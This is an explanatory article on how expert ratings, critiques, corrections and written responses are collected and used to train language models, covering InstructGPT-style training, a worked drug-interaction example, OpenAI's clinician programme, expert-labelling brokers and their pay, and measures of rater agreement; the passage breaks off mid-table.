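# Human expert feedback for training language models: ratings, critiques, selected examples and written responses

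## What expert feedback is and how it enters training

Human expert feedback is information that people with professional knowledge of a subject provide about how a language model should answer questions on that subject. A doctor may score a model's medical answers, choose the better of two, explain what is wrong with one, rewrite it, or write from scratch the answer it should have given. Chatbot developers pay lawyers, scientists and professional writers for similar work. They store these judgments and texts and use them to train or test the model.

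A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant. Given a medical question, it might answer, produce three more questions like it, or imitate a forum post by someone who was guessing, because a web page could plausibly continue in any of these ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem as a mismatch between two objectives, predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Expert feedback is used in the training that follows pretraining.

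### From pretrained model to assistant

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started from GPT-3, a pretrained model with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They trained it further in three stages and named the result InstructGPT.

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce those responses token by token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the written response, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, which is the language model seen as something that produces responses to prompts, with parameters $\theta$. The loss for one response, the quantity that training pushes down, is

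$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term depends on the probability the model gave to the token the writer used, given the prompt and the writer's earlier tokens. If the writer's next word is "pharmacist" and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, the term is about 3.0. Once training raises the probability to 0.8, the term falls to about 0.2. The formula weights all tokens equally, so an unexpected drug name adds no more to the loss than an equally unexpected adjective.

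The loss measures how closely the model matches the written response, which isn't quite the same as quality. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts in this stage and went through the data 16 times. The loss on held-out examples started rising after the first pass, but people's ratings of the model's output kept improving with more passes.

For the second stage, annotators ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a record of which is better, so a ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its usual last layer removed so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training raises the number for the preferred response relative to the number for the lower-ranked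 one.

The third stage, reinforcement learning (RL), used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the policy towards responses that score higher. Apart from one addition, the quantity that the team maximised was the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

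Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and the rest is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. If the policy now makes a response 20 times as likely as the SFT model did, the logarithm is about 3 and the response loses $3\beta$ of its reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what people like, and its estimates are least reliable on text unlike the text that people ranked. Without some limit on drift, training tends to run into over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality, as an expert would judge it, falls. The addition was some ordinary pretraining, which Ouyang and colleagues mixed in because RL alone had made the model worse at some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

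The annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. A separate group of annotators who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests the preference wasn't limited to the people whose judgments the model had learned from. On tasks where the response should have stuck to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

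Since 2022, researchers have developed methods that don't need the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each response, as *InstructionCP* (2024) describes in its review of earlier work. Language models have also taken over much of the judging, either by comparing responses or by scoring them against criteria that people wrote.

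### Domain experts and general annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to provide feedback for InstructGPT. It screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful output, but not for knowledge of medicine or law. Such people are general annotators. A domain expert has professional training or practice in the field of the task. Expertise therefore depends on the prompt as well as the person, so a cardiologist who judges an answer about capital gains tax is a general annotator for that task.

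The people who rank a model's outputs decide what it learns to aim for. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to human values more broadly. If doctors do the ranking instead of contractors, they notice different errors, but the loss functions stay the same.

Experts face two of the same difficulties as the contractors. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Their priorities also changed with the task. Helpfulness to the user came first when they labelled data for training, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A pharmacist who sees only a typed question also has to guess what the user wants, and she needs the developer to tell her whether to prefer a quick, usable answer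 or a cautious one.

### An example: ibuprofen with a blood-pressure tablet

Suppose a user writes, "I take ramipril for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" The model replies, "Yes, that's fine. Ibuprofen does not interact with ramipril. Take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, with food." Call this answer A. (The question and the answer are both inventions, for illustration.)

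The dose is right and agrees with *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* from the NHS, the British health service, which also recommends trying paracetamol first. But the reassurance is wrong, because according to the NHS's *Taking ramipril with other medicines and herbal supplements*, ibuprofen may affect how ramipril works, and patients should tell their doctor if they take it. Ibuprofen is an NSAID, a type of painkiller, and ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure medicine. Choosing Wisely Canada warns patients that NSAIDs can raise blood pressure and interfere with ACE inhibitors and diuretics (water tablets). NIDDK, the US government's kidney-disease institute, explains in *Keeping Kidneys Safe* that people who keep taking blood-pressure medicine while dehydrated may have too little pressure in their kidneys for them to filter normally, and that taking an NSAID then can stop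 the kidneys from protecting themselves.

Official advice differs in how strict it is. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, the text printed on American packets, tells people with high blood pressure to ask a doctor before use. Choosing Wisely Canada tells them not to take NSAIDs at all. Two competent pharmacists could therefore agree that answer A is wrong but disagree about what it should say instead.

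A general annotator could easily give answer A a high mark, because it is direct and friendly and the dose matches the packet. The false sentence reads just like the true ones. A few minutes of searching would expose this error, but for many professional questions a quick search isn't enough.

The model then produces a second response, answer B: "Ask your doctor or pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can affect how ramipril works." A pharmacist could give feedback in any of the following forms.

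| Form of feedback | The record | Usual way into training |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Answer A: 2 out of 7 | Trains a reward model, or selects the responses that SFT will copy |
| Preference pair | Answer B is better than answer A | Trains a reward model, or the policy directly |
| Critique | "'Does not interact' is false. Ibuprofen can make ramipril work less well and can harm the kidneys. The dose is correct." | The model rewrites the answer with the critique in its prompt, and SFT copies the rewrite |
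| Labelled exemplar with its reason | Answer A, kept as an example to avoid. Reason: "A correct dose after a false assurance makes it likely that the patient will act on it." | Serves as a worked example in a prompt, or as the worse half of a pair |
| Correction | Answer A, with "Yes, that's fine" changed to "Check with your doctor or pharmacist first" and "does not interact with ramipril" changed to "can affect how ramipril works". The dose stays, after the words "If they agree". | SFT target, or the better half of a pair with the original |
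| Ideal response | "Check with your doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. It can raise blood pressure, make ramipril work less well and harm the kidneys, especially if you are dehydrated or also take a water tablet. Try paracetamol first if you can take it." | SFT target |
| Rubric | Says to ask a doctor or pharmacist first: +5. Says that ibuprofen can affect ramipril: +3. Mentions the kidneys: +2. Suggests paracetamol: +2. Says that the two do not interact: −8. | A grader (a language model that scores in place of a person) applies it, and the total serves as the reward in RL |

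A developer can learn more from some of these records than from others. The score of 2 shows that the pharmacist disliked answer A, but not whether she objected to the reassurance or the dose. The preference pair doesn't show that B is good, and B in fact leaves out paracetamol and the kidneys. The critique identifies the fault, and the correction both identifies and fixes it. However, the correction changes only some of the tokens, and the SFT loss gives those no more weight than the ones the pharmacist left alone.

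*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, defines feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns something such as a number, a ranking or a piece of text. Five of the seven forms fit this definition. The ideal response and the rubric don't strictly fit, because the pharmacist can write either one before any model has answered the question. That makes them convenient to collect, but they aren't based on the particular model's mistakes. Fernandes and colleagues also acknowledge that a single function is a simplification, since different people may give contradictory feedback on the same output.

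Fernandes and colleagues' survey describes two routes into training. A developer can optimise the model on the feedback directly, or can first train a feedback model (a reward model is one kind) to judge new responses in the person's place. The form of the feedback doesn't determine which route a developer takes. For example, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate both demonstrations that people had written and model outputs that had received the highest possible rating, so it used ratings to select text for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Fernandes and colleagues point out that this approach discards the responses people rated lower, along with anything a developer could have learned from the mistakes in them.

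### On-policy and off-policy data

A response is on-policy if the model being trained produced it. All other responses are off-policy, including those from people, other models or older versions of the same model.

InstructGPT used both off-policy and on-policy data. The demonstrations for SFT were off-policy, because annotators wrote them. The responses in the RL stage were on-policy, but no person read them during training, and the reward model gave all the scores. The rankings are harder to classify because most of them covered output from the SFT models. The policy resembled those models closely at the start of RL and less closely as RL went on, so the human judgments slowly went out of date. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and then training a new reward model. Some of their own comparisons came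 from policies already trained with RL.

This matters a lot to anyone who pays experts by the hour. The pharmacist's ideal response can be reused for later models as long as the medical advice doesn't change. Her verdict on answer A becomes outdated sooner. Once the model no longer outputs the claim that the two drugs don't interact, another hundred verdicts on that claim will improve it very little. No expert has yet reviewed its new mistakes, which might include omitting any mention of water tablets.

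During SFT on off-policy text, the model always predicts the next token from the expert's preceding words. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including its errors, and the expert's text contains no examples of how to recover from them.

### A real case: OpenAI's mental-health work of 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is an account of a programme that combined several of these forms. In October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5. The aim was better responses to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, who talk about suicide or self-harm, or who have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI keeps a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them (psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners) did one or more of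 four kinds of work:

- writing ideal responses to mental-health prompts
- analysing model responses from a clinical point of view, which is close to critique
- rating the safety of responses from different models
- giving general guidance on the approach

OpenAI also built detailed guides, or "taxonomies", describing ideal and undesired behaviour in such conversations, and reviewed its definitions and policies with outside experts. It then used the guides to train and evaluate the model.

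To check the result, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the new model with earlier ones, including GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also compared the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, using automated tests on difficult conversations and estimates from live traffic.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses against GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them | Compliance in automated tests, August to October model | Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in live traffic |
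|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians' column is the most informative because people with relevant training read the responses. However, it shows only relative reductions, not the underlying rates. A 39% reduction could mean a drop from 40 bad responses in a hundred to about 24, or from 10 to about 6.

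The other two columns measure compliance with OpenAI's own guides. Outside experts had reviewed the definitions, which gives the scores some weight, but when a model trained on a guide scores well against that same guide, it mainly shows that the model learned the guide. None of the three columns measures whether distressed people fared better. A language model also did the grading in the automated tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports what look like the same results for two of the areas (0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance). Its metric is whether the grader found anything that OpenAI's policy disallows, which is a lower bar than a good clinical response. The results also don't show that clinicians would pass the same 92%.

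The big jumps in the automated tests, such as the rise from 27% to 92%, could also come partly from how OpenAI built the tests. It chose cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Suppose two equally good models each fail 30% of conversations, independently of each other. If a test keeps only the conversations that the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second scores 70%. OpenAI's selection was evidently less extreme, and the company says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI later described its offline tests as typically very long conversations seeded with bad behaviour from past models.

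The live-traffic estimates avoid that problem, but the relevant conversations are very rare, so small differences in detection methods can change the estimates a lot. OpenAI's initial estimate is that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The programme's main limitation as evidence about expert feedback is that OpenAI changed several things at once. Clinicians wrote responses, analysed them, rated them and gave advice, and OpenAI did not disclose which of these records it used for training and which it used only for testing. Alongside the new training, it expanded access to crisis hotlines, redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many ways unrelated to the clinicians' work. The falls of 39%, 52% and 42% therefore can't be credited to the ideal responses or the ratings, or even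 confidently to the clinicians as a group. To measure what the ideal responses contributed, OpenAI would have had to train two copies of the same model, one with them and one without, and have clinicians judge both, but it reported no such comparison.

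## Recruiting experts, instructing them and measuring their agreement

OpenAI could call on its own network of clinicians for its mental-health work. A developer without such a network can go to a broker, a company that finds and vets specialists, pays them by the hour and sells their work to AI developers. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are three of the best known. Either way, an expert's opinion goes through several steps before a model can train on it, and most of those steps can introduce errors.

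### One task, from request to accepted record

Suppose a developer wants pharmacists to score 2,000 model answers to questions like the one about ibuprofen and ramipril. This example is invented, but most of the steps below come from real projects. The developer first writes a specification that states the experts' profession, the country where they must be licensed, how many experts will score each answer, and what each record must contain, such as a score from 1 to 7 and a sentence of explanation.

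To find experts, Mercor offers people $250 for referring a new recruit, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint. Fortune (2026) describes three steps in Mercor's screening: an application, an interview conducted by an AI system and tailored to the applicant's field, and a review by Mercor's staff. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported in October 2026 that the company claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. It also reported that the interviewing software analyses cadence and pacing as well as content, and that some rejected applicants with PhDs couldn't work out why they had failed.

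An interview can establish that a pharmacist knows what an ACE inhibitor is, but noticing one false sentence in a fluent, friendly answer is a different skill. The developer can test this skill directly by giving her some answers with known faults and checking whether she finds them.

The next step is to write guidelines that define each score. For the ramipril question, they should say whether "ask your doctor first" is enough or whether the answer must also explain the risk. If the guidelines leave that open, each pharmacist will decide for herself, and their different decisions will later appear as disagreement in the developer's data.

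Trial tasks reveal such gaps early. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, a study of mental-health responses, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) held a 90-minute session in which three psychiatrists went through the rating scales, scored practice examples and discussed where their scores differed. A developer can use such a session to fix problems in the guidelines as well as to train the raters.

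The paid work varies. Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to grade how well an AI system writes a financial memo or drafts a legal brief, according to Fortune. Others write clinical cases, legal questions or mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS reports. Finding such problems gets harder as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, constructs problems that he believes no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT then answers them in half an hour.

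In a careful project, a second pharmacist then scores the same answer without seeing the first score. The developer accepts the record if the two scores are close. Otherwise an adjudicator, typically someone more senior, reads both explanations and decides. A second score roughly doubles the cost of each answer, so a developer may collect one only for a sample of answers. The Journal's account of Mercor mentions software that monitors contractors but no second reviewer, and it is unclear how often brokers pay for one.

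The accepted record should include both scores, both explanations, the adjudicator's decision and the version of the guidelines in use at the time. A developer that keeps only a final score of 4 can't later tell whether both experts rated the answer 4 or one rated it 2 and the other 6.

### Pay and scale

Brokers pay specialists much more than ordinary data workers. In *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, published a month after the October listings in the table below, Malone (2026) put the rate for specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more. The October figures come from a Bloomberg report, relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Surge AI figure comes from *The AI Training Rate Card*, in which the job board AITraining.jobs published its own count of public listings.

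| Work | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | up to $400 | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS |
| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Mercor's listings, via Dagens PS |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Mercor's listings, via Dagens PS |
| Poets at Mercor | up to $150 | Wall Street Journal, via Mint |
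| Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI | $300 | AITraining.jobs, 4 December 2026 |
| The same fields at Volga Partners | $24 | AITraining.jobs, 4 December 2026 |
| AI trainers of all kinds, average | $31 | Mercor's compilation from job sites, via Dagens PS |

The two figures for lawyers differ because $400 was the most a recruiter offered a civil rights attorney, while $60–150 is Mercor's general range. Average pay is lower than the headline rates. Mercor's website gave an average of $86 an hour in January 2026, according to Fortune, and $111 later in the year, according to Dagens PS. Workers can also earn less than the advertised rate. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, cited by Dagens PS, found a company promising at least €26 an hour for data labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

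Mercor is growing fast by its own account. It said it was paying its experts about $1.5 million a day in October 2025, according to Exame's *Fundada por bolsistas, startup de IA já vale US$ 10 bilhões* (2025), and about $2 million a day in January 2026, according to Fortune. It now claims more than $4 million a day in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that its network exceeds 100,000 people, and the company claims "millions of domain experts" on its website. At $111 an hour, $4 million buys about 36,000 hours, a full day's work for some 4,500 people. Most people in the network must therefore work for Mercor only occasionally or not at all.

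Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Foody claims $3 billion in annualised gross revenue and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to Fast Company, via Dagens PS. Scale AI was worth about $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Exame reports that Google and OpenAI then stopped working with Scale AI amid doubts about its neutrality. Orders show a broker what each customer's models are bad at, which would be reason enough to avoid a broker half owned by a competitor.

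Foody also told Fast Company that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so. If he is right, brokers are under pressure to accept weaker candidates and to get more tasks out of each hour.

### How working conditions damage the data

An anonymous communications specialist, whom Bianet calls Victoria, worked for a leading AI developer through a broker. She says the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she and her colleagues weren't paid for tasks that ran over. A pharmacist rating answers on these terms would lose money if looking something up took her past the limit. She would still catch the errors she recognised on sight, but she would miss more of those that needed checking, and her hurried scores would look the same as careful ones in the data.

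Victoria also describes rubrics that kept changing and team leaders who rarely answered questions about them. Suppose "ask your doctor first" is an acceptable answer under Tuesday's guidelines, but by Thursday answers must explain the risk. Identical answers then receive different scores, and a reward model trained on both days' scores can't account for the difference unless the data includes the version of the guidelines. The project's workforce tripled in the same period, so about two-thirds of the people applying those rubrics were new to them.

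Projects can also stop without warning. Deniz, another of Bianet's anonymous sources, had worked for the Russian company Yandex for two years when his team of 30 learned by e-mail that their project was over. If such a project later resumes with different people, they have to learn the guidelines from the start, and their scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report on American data workers, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the same workforce's problems. None of this evidence shows how much worse the labels became, and unhappy contractors are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But the incentives are clear enough to give a developer reason to ask its broker how workers are paid for slow tasks.

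Contractors' use of AI causes a different problem. Mercor makes its workers install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from having a chatbot write their critiques, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had caught some doing it. If a pharmacist submits a chatbot's critique that wrongly states that ibuprofen doesn't interact with ramipril, the record repeats the mistake the developer wanted an expert to correct. The usual check, measuring agreement between contractors, won't reliably catch this, because two contractors who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree.

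Surveillance and contract terms may also put off some of the experts developers most want. Mercor faced several class actions in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers, according to Bianet. Laura Kittel, an academic, told the Journal that she read Mercor's contract as giving the company free rights to her past and future papers, and that its AI assistant refused to amend the contract. Mercor says the clause covers only material that workers choose to use in a project.

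### A university team that ran short of expert data

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) studied experts at work much more closely in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*. They followed a team at a private American university for 12 weeks in summer 2025. Three developers were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching, and the experts were mostly consultants from the university's teaching centre. Szymanski joined the team and observed it for about 71 hours.

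The developers wanted recordings of real consultations to train and test the model, but they never got them. Lecturers sometimes bring consultants problems that could hurt their careers, and the developers learned that recording would change the conversations and discourage people from coming. They recorded four staged consultations instead. The transcripts were full of fillers and short replies, needed heavy editing and didn't read like a typed chat.

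The team built a chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem and paid experts by the hour to answer it in writing. Eighteen experts produced a little over 130 dialogues, about seven each. One consultant could manage only two or three in a 15-to-20-minute sitting because the simulated lecturer kept raising the same problems. The consultant said that speaking would be less tiring than typing, and was uneasy about giving "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. Experts also said they would have been less comfortable doing this for a commercial company, so a broker might have had even more trouble recruiting them.

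The developers judged the experts' 130 dialogues too few and too similar for fine-tuning, so they generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues in the same style and trained the chatbot on those. They didn't have time to check the synthetic dialogues directly and looked only at what the model produced after training, so no expert had approved the advice in them. If the synthetic consultant gave poor advice about, say, a disruptive student, the chatbot was trained on it.

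The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve a draft list of criteria that a language model would use to judge the chatbot. Several experts lost track of whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. They also couldn't see how rewording a criterion would change the judging model's scores, so they made only small edits. The developers then asked experts to rate whole conversations, but reading each one, deciding which criteria applied, and giving and justifying scores proved too tedious to continue.

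The developers took over the rating, saying they had learned in the workshops how experts would apply the criteria. The language model also scored responses. The team adjusted the model's prompt until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, which makes their later agreement less impressive. The technical lead complained that small additions to the prompt could still change the scores.

Szymanski and colleagues studied how the team made decisions. They didn't test whether the 1,000 synthetic dialogues produced a better adviser than the experts' 130 would have. One small academic team also can't represent companies with far larger budgets. More money would have solved some of the team's problems by letting it hire more consultants for more hours, but not the confidentiality problem, which also applies to doctors and lawyers.

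### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Once at least two experts have judged the same responses, a developer can measure their agreement. Percent agreement is the share of responses on which they give the same verdict. Suppose two clinicians mark each of 100 responses as desirable or undesirable. Each marks 70 as desirable, and they agree on 74.

| | Second clinician: desirable | Second clinician: undesirable | Total |
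|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: desirable | 57 | 13 | 70 |
| First clinician: undesirable | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Some of that agreement would occur even if neither clinician read anything. If each marked 70 responses as desirable at random, both would choose "desirable" for about 49 of the 100 (0.7 × 0.7) and "undesirable" for about 9 (0.3 × 0.3). Chance alone would produce 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

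$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.38$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. These two clinicians got 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

In the table, the second clinician objected to only 17 (57%) of the 30 responses that the first marked as undesirable, whereas agreement on the desirable responses was 81%. The much lower agreement on undesirable responses is more worrying because those are the ones a developer most wants to find.

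Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. With the same 74% agreement, it rises to 0.48 if each clinician marks 50 responses as desirable, and falls to about −0.02 if each marks 85. In the second case they agree on 72 good responses and only 2 bad ones, about what they would get by guessing at the same rates. Percent agreement and kappa are therefore not much use unless the share of each verdict is also reported.

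### How far experts have agreed

OpenAI described its clinicians' reliability as "fair" but reported only their percent agreement, the 71–77% given in the previous section. It didn't report the share of responses that the clinicians marked as desirable, so outsiders can't calculate kappa. If the share was 70%, as in the example, kappa was between 0.31 and 0.45. If it was 50%, kappa was between 0.42 and 0.54. For comparison, Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which found kappas from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Clinicians diagnosing patients, however, have much more information than a typed exchange provides.

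Jafari and colleagues' own results are lower. They wrote 90 prompts covering conditions from ADHD to suicidal thoughts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The three psychiatrists, who didn't know which model had written each answer, scored all 360 from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits scores on a scale. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters or from error. Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.60 or more is good.

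| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
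| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 |

Even correctness, which one might expect to be the most factual of the eight, reached only 0.204. Averaging several psychiatrists' ratings helps but is expensive. By the standard formula behind the right-hand column, a developer would need five psychiatrists per response to reach 0.60 on the pooled scores and 16 to reach it on boundaries. The result would be a steady estimate of what the average psychiatrist thinks, which could still be the wrong standard.

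The boundaries factor concerns how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the two were applying clear but different rules. C gave a high mark only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

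Jafari and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous topics. Scores for responses about suicidal thoughts deviated by 0.598 points on average, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The difference is statistically significant, but it is about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, and the average deviation was slightly higher for hallucinations (0.602) than for suicidal thoughts.

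An ICC can be low because raters are far apart or because the responses are too similar in quality, much as kappa collapses when nearly every response is desirable. Typical deviations of about half a point suggest that similar quality was partly responsible here. The paper also describes its two harm scales inconsistently. In the description of the method, 5 is the best score, but in the discussion of the results, high scores mean more harm, so the claim that rater C saw the most harm could be backwards. The panel was also very small, with three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for replication.

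Their numbers don't contradict OpenAI's. One yes-or-no verdict on a whole response is easier to agree on than eight separate five-point scores.

### What to do when experts disagree

The right remedy depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose three pharmacists score answer A, which wrongly says ibuprofen doesn't interact with ramipril. Two miss the false sentence and give the answer 5, and the third gives it 2. The first two made an error that can be checked in a reference book, and they would presumably change their scores if the third showed them the entry.

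Now suppose they score answer B. One pharmacist thinks it is enough to send the patient to a doctor or pharmacist. Another follows Choosing Wisely Canada's stricter advice and marks the answer down. They can't resolve this by checking a reference book, because official advice is divided. Their professional views differ, and each would give the same score again next week.

Majority vote works well against careless mistakes that are independent. If each of three experts is right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But the vote on answer A would be wrong because two experts missed the same thing, as people in a hurry tend to do. On answer B, the result depends on which experts the developer happened to hire. Similarly, if rater A gives a response 4 for boundaries and rater C gives it 2, the average of 3 matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

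**Dropping outliers** means discarding the score that lies furthest from the others. HelpSteer3 used a filter of this type. It removes typing errors and scores from people who misread the scale, but on answer A it would also remove the score from the only pharmacist who noticed the mistake. Before deleting an outlier, a developer should at least read the explanation given with it.

**Adjudication** is the best remedy for answer A, since the adjudicator can look up the interaction. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists, because the panel had already held a calibration session, the remaining differences came from clinical philosophy, and adjudicating means assuming that there is a correct answer. They also warn that longer discussion might produce agreement through conformity, so that the labels would reflect group dynamics rather than three independent judgments.

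Rewriting the guidelines could have improved agreement on the boundaries scores more than Jafari and colleagues suggest. A and C disagreed about what a good response must include, but they would surely agree on whether a given response says it comes from an AI. A developer could ask them that question and decide for itself how much the reminder is worth. Agreement would rise sharply, but the experts' values would still conflict. The developer would have settled the conflict by policy, so a higher kappa would show that the experts had followed the policy, not that the policy was right. Responses scored before the change would also need rescoring.

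Some disagreement comes from missing information, and better guidelines can't fix that. One of the psychiatrists described having to imagine the person receiving each response, and said a colleague might imagine someone else. A pharmacist who pictures a healthy 40-year-old will judge answer B differently from one who pictures a dehydrated 80-year-old on water tablets. Adding the patient's age and other medicines to the prompt would remove that source of disagreement, although real users often leave such details out.

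A developer can usually tell error from a difference of view by looking for patterns. Differences of view tend to run in one direction. For example, rater A scored higher than rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. But a rater who scores more harshly can produce the same pattern without disagreeing about which response is better. Asking experts for their reasons helps to separate error from a difference of view, as does showing them some responses twice, since an expert who contradicts her own earlier score is probably guessing. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists scored each response only once, so part of their disagreement may have been ordinary inconsistency.

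When disagreement between experts reflects real differences, Jafari and colleagues recommend **keeping the spread of labels**. Experts would state their clinical approach before they start, and the developer would store it with each of their scores. A reward model could then learn to predict how psychiatrists with different approaches would score a response. On topics where experts disagree widely, the developer could also have the model behave more cautiously or send the conversation to a person. Jafari and colleagues didn't train a model on labels like these, so their study doesn't establish that this method produces better responses.

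The developer must still choose what the model will say. A crisis hotline can give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits callers in danger. The developer of a general chatbot can't make that choice in advance, because the next user may be curious or in crisis. Jafari and colleagues leave open how a model could distinguish between them and change its standard during a conversation.

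## Scores and comparisons

A pharmacist reviewing a model's answer spends most of her time reading and checking it. Recording her verdict as a number or a choice adds only a few seconds. These verdicts are also easy to train on, because the standard methods need only a number for each response or the order of two responses.

### What the expert records

The model could give two more answers to the question about ibuprofen and ramipril. Answer C tells the user to ask a pharmacist, explains the risk to the kidneys and suggests paracetamol. Answer D is just a refusal to give medical advice.

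| Variant | Example of the record | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | A: 2 out of 7. B: 5 out of 7. | A reward model learns to predict the number |
| Scores on several dimensions | A: correctness 1, coherence 4 (both from 0 to 4) | A reward model learns to predict each number |
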